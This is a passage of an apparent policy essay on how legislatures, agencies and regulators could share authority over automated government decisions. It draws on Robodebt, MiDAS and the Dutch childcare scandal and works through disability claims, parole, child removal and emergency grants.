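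No professional body played a visible part while the schemes were running, although lawyers were central to two of them. The royal commission sent material to the Law Society of the Australian Capital Territory in 2023, more than three years after Robodebt ended. The lawyer who wrote the 2017 opinion under pressure was in a similar position to a doctor whose manager wants them to sign refusals.

Suppliers seem to have mattered least. Officials conceived Robodebt themselves, and the Dutch rule was a legal one. Michigan bought its software, but the state set the penalties and the agency chose to issue accusations without checking them.

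### What known failures leave out

These three schemes are famous because nobody stopped them in time. When a government lawyer stops a scheme internally, no scandal or inquiry follows. If Australian officials had accepted their lawyers' advice in 2014, Robodebt would not have gone ahead, and almost nobody would have heard of it.

Studying only the schemes that went ahead can reverse a ranking of institutions. Suppose agency lawyers object to 100 unlawful schemes, ministers drop 90 of them, and courts eventually stop eight of the remaining ten. Someone who studied only those ten would find that legal advice failed every time and that courts succeeded eight times out of ten. But the lawyers' advice stopped 90 schemes before they hurt anybody, while the courts stopped eight after they had. The real numbers are unknown because governments rarely publish the proposals they abandon.

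The three cases may also understate how long bad systems usually last, because all three were found and stopped. Robodebt came to light through journalists, litigants, a royal commission and a class action. A similar scheme in a country without those, or one that took small sums from people who never complained, might still be running.

The three cases also cannot isolate the effect of any one institution. The Solicitor-General gave his advice because someone had sued, and the lawsuits followed two years of press coverage. Michigan's agency faced a lawsuit, reporters and auditors within a few months. The cases also differ too much in law, politics and software to show whether courts are better than auditors.

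The three cases can refute general claims, because one counterexample is enough. Eight years of Dutch rulings count against the claim that courts will catch an unfair scheme. The ombudsman's April 2017 report counts against relying on an ombudsman, and the Australian Cabinet paper's failure to mention averaging counts against trusting agencies to follow their own experts.

The cases also show that simple software can do great harm. A limit that applied only to AI would probably not have covered Robodebt or MiDAS. More capable models would remove some of the faults, since a current model could read payslips and ask a claimant about the weeks she did not work. They would not have helped the Dutch parents, because the strict rule would have produced the same demands however well the software read the file.

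In each case, at least a year passed between the first warning and the end of the scheme, and the people who gave the early warnings could not make anyone act on them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) addressed this by recommending that officials attach legal advice to Cabinet proposals, that the tribunal publish its important first-tier rulings, and that a body have the power to audit automated decisions. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the changes to the budget process and to agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. The government has promised a general legal framework for automated decisions but has not yet created it.

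## Dividing the decision among institutions

For warnings like those from the Australian and Dutch government lawyers to have force, someone must decide beforehand who can reject which parts of a plan. The benefits agency's request raises five questions: whether it may automate refusals at all, to what degree, with what error rates and thresholds, with what safeguards, and whether a particular claimant's outcome was right. A tribunal usually answers the last question on appeal. Legislatures, agencies and regulators can share the other four in several ways.

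### Four ways to share the questions

| | Statute first | General duties | Case-by-case approval | Single regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May the agency automate? | Legislature, use by use | Agency | Elected body, use by use | Regulator, within statutory bans |
| To what degree? | Legislature | Agency | Agency proposes, elected body approves | Regulator |
| What error rates and thresholds? | Usually the agency | Agency | Agency proposes, elected body may add conditions | Regulator, through codes of practice |
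| What safeguards? | Legislature | Legislature or central rule-maker | Elected body, as conditions of approval | Legislature in outline, regulator in detail |
| If nobody has acted | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden for listed uses | Forbidden for high-risk systems, if they need prior approval |

Requiring a statute before public bodies automate decisions, as Germany does for fully automated ones, has the best claim to legitimacy. But a statute that lets a computer decide disability claims normally leaves the agency to choose the decision threshold, so the legislature decides little beyond whether to automate.

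General duties cause the least delay, because an agency can start as soon as it believes it complies. Canada's directive works this way except at its highest level of risk, and British law mostly does too. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, defended the British approach to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. He said that existing law applies to AI as it does to other statistical methods, and that regulators mostly check compliance after release (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). The main exception he gave was the conditions on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

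Another MP asked him who was responsible for ethical standards in government AI, for example in benefits. Narayan replied that each department was responsible for its own, while the Government Digital Service worked on shared standards. When she asked what powers that service had to enforce them, he offered to write to her because the subject was outside his portfolio. Under this arrangement, a benefits agency would largely judge its own use of AI until somebody complained.

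### Approving each major use

Green wants to replace human oversight of each decision with what he calls institutional oversight, in which the agency must prove its case before it uses a system for high-stakes decisions. It would work in two stages. The agency first writes a justification that answers roughly four questions:

1. Does the use cross a red line? Green thinks some uses, such as predictive policing, are wrong however accurate the system becomes.
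2. How much discretion does the decision need? The more it depends on weighing conflicting goals in an individual case, the smaller the system's part should be.
3. How trustworthy is the system for this task? The agency needs tests of its accuracy and fairness, and people must be able to inspect its code and training data. Higher stakes call for stronger evidence.
4. Do officials decide better with the system than without it? The agency should test this in a laboratory, with lay people and then with its own staff, and plan how to monitor it afterwards.

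Green would let an automated system do most or all of the work when a decision needs little discretion and the system is trustworthy, and would leave the decision entirely to people when it needs much discretion and the system is untrustworthy. In mixed cases, he would have people decide by default, with help from a system only if research shows that the help improves their decisions.

The disability test requires considerable discretion, so Green would not let even an excellent system refuse claims alone. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 6% of valid claims, the system alone 2%, and officials using the system 4%. The combination passes his fourth question because it improves on officials, though the system alone would make fewer mistakes. Green reasons that software applies predetermined rules and so cannot exercise discretion. That assumption was safer in 2022 than it is now, when a model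 can respond to an unusual detail in a file.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the justification and approves or rejects it. Green's local example is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report on the technology's uses and effects, and the council discusses it at an open meeting and then votes. For state and federal agencies, Green suggests the public comment procedure that American agencies already follow when they write regulations. This is a weaker check, because the agency makes the final decision itself after considering the comments, and opponents then have to go to court to challenge it.

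*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026), a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, would give Congress the final vote on some federal AI systems. O'Keefe compares this to the Senate's power to confirm senior officials. Soldiers and civil servants restrain a president partly because they have consciences and can go to prison, whereas an AI system might obey any order. O'Keefe argues that if one system can do the work of a whole department, choosing it matters at least as much as choosing the department's head. He also thinks legislators can judge a particular system put before them, though they cannot write rules in advance for every choice a designer makes.

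The version that LawAI published works like this:

1. Congress lists protected uses, such as criminal investigation, prosecution and domestic intelligence, and bans AI in them by default.
2. It approves some things in advance, including testing and simple, narrow systems.
3. For any other system, the President sends Congress a report with the test results, the safeguards, the permitted users and purposes, and the changes the executive may make later.
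4. Congress negotiates and passes an ordinary Act for that deployment. The ban still covers every other system.
5. Officials who wilfully break the ban, and suppliers who wilfully help them, face civil and criminal penalties.

The obvious objection is that Congress struggles to pass ordinary laws. O'Keefe accepts that this is a reasonable concern and proposes a research office with separate staff for the majority and minority parties, so that each side has advisers it trusts. The number of uses to review is a further difficulty. American agencies reported 445 high-impact uses of AI in 2025, and a committee that sat 100 days a year and spent one day on each would need more than four years. The list of protected uses therefore has to be short, and O'Keefe expects it to leave out much of many agencies' work. Disability benefits, for example, might well be left out.

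The vote also restrains a president more than it would a prime minister, because a president who wants a system has to win over legislators he does not control. In Britain or Australia, ministers could usually get their own proposal through the lower house, so the procedure would mainly make them publish their evidence.

### One regulator for everything

In September 2026, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses of Parliament, recommended a single regulator. The committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) summarises its plan for an AI Bill that would sort systems by risk, ban some uses and require prior approval for others that pose a high risk to human rights. An independent statutory body would set codes of practice, monitor harms, take complaints and punish wrongdoing. The committee also wants stronger rules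 on automated decisions, and says that the mere presence of a "human in the loop" does not amount to meaningful involvement.

*UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Joint Committee on Human Rights prefers broad principles in the Act and details in codes that the regulator can update more quickly. This resembles Scherer's division, in which legislatures choose goals and agencies fill in details. The committee would also place duties on the companies that design systems, because it found that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their products.

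Prior approval would be a large change. Computer Weekly reported that three of the existing regulators, including those for data protection and communications, have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, which no developed country would leave without their own regulator. The comparison fits a benefits system imperfectly, because a drug trial can count the patients who recover, while the judgment of whether a claimant's illness "substantially limits" her life depends partly on who reads the file.

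The government missed its 14 November deadline to reply, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), in which campaigners and academics asked for a Bill. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control over AI systems, according to his office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Two days later, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that ministers would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek common international safeguards before introducing a dedicated law at home.

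Burnham's principle leaves the degree of automation open, since an official with five minutes for each file is still formally in control. An international agreement on increasingly capable AI is unlikely to set an error rate for disability claims. The committee's plan may cause further delay, because its Bill would also cover private companies and prohibit very powerful systems that could escape human control. Ministers who object to those provisions have a reason to postpone the ones that protect claimants.

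### What happens if nobody acts

British agencies may go on automating within the existing duties while ministers negotiate. If a statute had to come first, they could not start until one passed. The default matters most because legislatures are slow and often do nothing, so it may apply for years.

Suppose the benefits agency's officials wrongly refuse 300 valid claims a month, while a poor automated system would wrongly refuse 500 and a good one 100. The table shows how many more people each month of inaction harms than the better choice would.

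| | Allowed until someone forbids it | Forbidden until someone allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Poor system | 200 a month | 0 |
| Good system | 0 | 200 a month |

On these figures the two defaults look equally risky. But the people who want the delay to end are different in each case. If the law forbids a good system, the agency wants a change, and it has test results, lawyers and a minister. If the law allows a poor system, the refused claimants want a change, and many are ill and don't know that others are in the same position. Suppose the agency would need six months to win permission, and claimants 24 months to win a ban. Forbidding a good system would then cost 1,200 wrongful refusals, and allowing a poor one would cost 4,800. If *p* is the chance that the system is poor, forbidding is the better default when:

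4,800 × *p* > 1,200 × (1 − *p*)

This holds whenever *p* is above one in five. An agency could rebut that presumption with strong evidence that its system beats its officials, but until it has run the tests, nobody can say that *p* is one in five or lower.

Who gains from delay depends on what the law already allows. If it allows automation, the agency saves on staff and the supplier keeps its contract while the legislature does nothing. If it forbids automation, officials keep their jobs, doctors continue to do assessments, and opponents get what they want without having to persuade anyone. A finance ministry may be content either way, because wrongful refusals and long queues both postpone spending.

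The calculation leaves out the months that claimants wait for an answer, and counting them would favour automation. It also assumes that the agency wants what is good for claimants. An agency might never ask for permission to use a system that searches tax records for people who are entitled to the benefit but have never applied, because paying them would cost the treasury money. A ban on such a system could then last indefinitely and harm the people it was meant to protect.

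The default can also differ by outcome. The law could let a system pay claims without an official's review but forbid it to refuse them. Under threshold B, the system would pay 58,000 people immediately, and about 25 officials could spend an hour on each of the other 42,000 files, instead of 60 officials deciding every claim. The agency would still pay 1,600 invalid claims without review. Those errors would cost the treasury money, but the treasury is far better able than a claimant to notice its losses and demand a change.

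### Expiry dates and triggers for review

If a permission lapses after three years, the default returns unless a majority votes to renew it. But a poor new version of a model can do a lot of harm in that time, so the permission also needs triggers for an earlier review.

One trigger is the error rate. Each month, a panel independent of the agency could re-examine 400 randomly chosen refusals. Under threshold B, about 8.6% of refusals are wrong, so the panel should find about 34. If an update doubled the number of wrongful refusals, their share would rise to about 16% and the panel would find about 63. A trigger set at 50 wrongful refusals would seldom go off by chance and would catch such an update in its first full month more than nine times in ten. The reviews would take 4,800 hours a year, the work of about three officials.

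Appeals can't replace the sample because so few people appeal, but they are better at showing what kind of mistake the system makes. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) argue in *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* that letting people challenge decisions is part of treating them fairly and can also help an agency discover systemic errors. If ten people with epilepsy appealed successfully, the panel would know where to look next.

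The other trigger is a change to the model, the agency's instructions or the data. Before switching versions, the agency could run both on the same 10,000 old files and count the answers that differ. It should not rely on the total number of errors, because a new version might wrongly refuse 3,600 people a year, as the old one did, but refuse more people with fluctuating illnesses and fewer with injuries. If 2% of the answers changed, the update would alter about 2,000 outcomes a year. O'Keefe's proposal offers a model for the details. Under it, Congress would list the changes it permits, such as security fixes, and forbid others.

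Crossing a trigger has to have an automatic effect. If the only effect is a report, managers can ignore it, as the Australian department ignored its tribunal. A statute could instead require the agency to return to the previous version, or stop automatic refusals, within 14 days unless the regulator agrees otherwise. The agency would then have a reason to test carefully beforehand.

### When everyone can blame someone else

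Dividing the decision creates a risk that nobody will be accountable for it. After a wrongful refusal, the legislature can point out that it delegated the details, and the regulator that the agency supplied the test results. The agency can point out that the regulator approved those results, and the supplier that the agency chose the threshold.

This happened on a small scale in Detroit after a false facial recognition match led to a wrongful arrest. Green reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief, who had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, called the failure "a horrible investigation". The force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, neither of whom had a say in whether it should own the system.

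Extra checks can make things worse if reviewers rely on each other. Suppose one careful reviewer stops 70 of every 100 unlawful schemes, so 30 get through. A second, equally careful and independent reviewer would cut that to 9. But if each reviewer relaxes because the other exists, and stops only 40% of the unlawful schemes that reach it, 36 get through.

The objection to dividing the decision is strongest under four conditions. The first is that two bodies share the same question, so neither has to answer it. The second is that one body accepts the other's account without testing it, much as the Australian Ombudsman did with Robodebt. The third is that ministers can cite an approval for years as a defence against critics. The fourth is that the person who takes the blame had no power to change the system, as with the Detroit detective.

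The objection that dividing the decision blurs responsibility is much weaker when one named body answers each question, publishes its reasons at the time and can stop the scheme. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws a relevant lesson from American administrative law, though his subject is whether AI systems should help govern AI. Courts that cannot judge whether an expert agency made the best choice can still check that it gave its true reasons and did not invent better ones afterwards. A regulator that approved a threshold for automated decisions would have to state publicly what rate of wrongful refusals it accepted. If it had relied on false test results, the published record would show who supplied them.

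Even a minister who makes the whole decision alone can blame the software or an official, and there may be no other body with the records to contradict him.

### Four decisions

Caputo also notes that legislatures should delegate for specific, limited purposes and may reserve some matters for themselves. How much they should reserve depends on the decision. The table gives one defensible division of authority for four decisions.

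| | Tax by fixed arithmetic | Disability claim | Removing a child | Parole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May a system decide? | Legislature: yes | Legislature: yes to pay, no to refuse | Legislature: no | Legislature: no |
| Highest degree | Legislature: decides alone | Legislature: recommends refusals | Legislature: informs social workers | Legislature: informs the board |
| Error rates and thresholds | Tax agency, with an outside auditor | Legislature sets a limit, regulator approves the threshold | Regulator, for tools that rank reports | Legislature sets a limit, regulator tests the tool |
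| Safeguards | Legislature | Legislature | Courts and the social workers' professional body | Legislature and courts |
| One person's outcome | Tax tribunal | Official, then tribunal | Judge | Parole board, then court |

If a tax is 20% of income above 12,000, a person who earned 30,000 owes 3,600, and an official would only add delay. One general Act can permit automation of all such tax assessments, and an auditor can check the code against it. The strongest objection is that Robodebt also used fixed arithmetic but applied it to the wrong figures. The Act should therefore permit automation only with figures that the law itself makes the basis of the tax, and an official should resolve any conflict between two records.

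For disability claims, the legislature can vote on a consequence rather than a score, which it cannot sensibly vote on. For example, it could require that the agency wrongly refuse no more than 3% of valid claims. That limit would rule out threshold B, and no one in parliament would need to understand the software. The regulator would test whether the agency keeps to the limit. A medical council could add a duty on any doctors who assess claimants.

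The best argument against this division is that human review can add more errors than it removes once systems improve. If a system wrongly refuses only 2% of valid claims, and the reversal rates are those assumed for threshold B, human review would save 600 people from a wrongful refusal but add 1,940 wrongful payments. On accuracy alone, the review is worthwhile only if a wrongful refusal is more than three times as bad as a wrongful payment. A legislature that still wants the review for other reasons should have to reaffirm that choice each time the permission comes up for renewal.

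Wrongly removing a child can damage a family permanently, and failing to remove a child in danger can lead to the child's death. The decision rests on facts that are seldom in a database, such as whether a grandmother could move in. In many countries a judge must approve a lasting removal after hearing the parents and someone who speaks for the child. This procedure suits Fuller's test well. A score should not count as evidence in that hearing. Suppose 10,000 reports reach a social services department and 100 involve a child in serious danger. A tool that flags 90 of those children and 5% of the others will flag 495 children who are not in danger, so more than five of every six flags would be wrong.

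Banning the tool altogether could leave some children unfound. On the same figures, if staff would have found only 60 of the 100 children by themselves, the tool could lead them to another 30, so it makes sense to let it help decide whom to visit first. The strongest objection is that social workers may not be able to treat a score as mere information, because they will face an inquiry if they wrongly ignore a high score but have an excuse if they wrongly follow one. The professional body could reduce that pressure by protecting members who record good reasons for disagreeing, but it can't control how newspapers or ministers react.

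A parole board often has to decide whether a prisoner would be dangerous if released, which is close to pure prediction. Green thinks algorithms suit such problems better than decisions that balance several goals, so the objection to a human decision is harder to answer here than in the case of a child. If a tested tool predicts reoffending better than the board does, leaving the decision to the board may keep harmless people in prison and release dangerous ones.

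The division of responsibility should depend partly on what the evidence can show. Suppose a parole board considers 1,000 prisoners and releases 400, of whom 80 reoffend. Nobody learns what the other 600 would have done, so if a tool that predicts reoffending would have released some of them, nobody can directly measure how often it would have been wrong. Records also count only arrests or convictions, so they miss unreported crimes. An independent regulator could reduce this uncertainty. The legislature should decide how much risk the public must bear. The prison service should not set the cut-off score for release, because it is short of cells in some years and worried about bad publicity in others. Prisoners should be able to see their scores and how the tool produced them.

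### Emergency grants

Suppose an epidemic closes workplaces and the government promises a grant within two weeks. A million people apply. If each claim took an hour, the agency's 60 officials would need ten years to decide them all. If an automated system paid most claims and sent 200,000 proposed refusals to officials, as the rule for disability claims requires, the last of those applicants would wait two years, which is too long for an emergency grant.

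The agency therefore has to let the system refuse people on its own or pay everybody who applies. Suppose 850,000 applicants qualify and 150,000 do not, and a filter stops nine in ten of the ineligible but also one in ten of the eligible. It prevents 135,000 wrongful payments and leaves 85,000 entitled people with nothing. On those figures, the filter is worth using only if a wrongful refusal is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a wrongful payment. A wrongful refusal is probably worse than that during a lockdown, when a refused person cannot find work. The emergency that makes automation unavoidable may therefore also justify a much looser threshold for payment than in an ordinary year, so a limit written into a statute beforehand could easily be wrong.

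Paying first and checking later avoids many refusals but leaves some people with debts to repay. Robodebt and the Dutch childcare demands both harmed people by claiming money back, so an emergency law could let the system make payments on its own but require an official to examine each case before recovering anything. It could also let people who are refused reapply immediately with new evidence, which South African applicants could not submit on appeal.

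Expiry dates are harder to make work because the agency needs another way to do the job when the permission lapses, and an agency built for an emergency never had one. If the permission to approve payments automatically lapsed, the people it was meant to protect would lose their income. If only the permission to refuse them automatically lapsed, the government would have to pay every applicant or hire thousands of officials. Legislators would probably renew both permissions whatever the error rates were. South Africa's pandemic grant is still running after more than six years, and the agency in charge says it cannot go back to human decisions.
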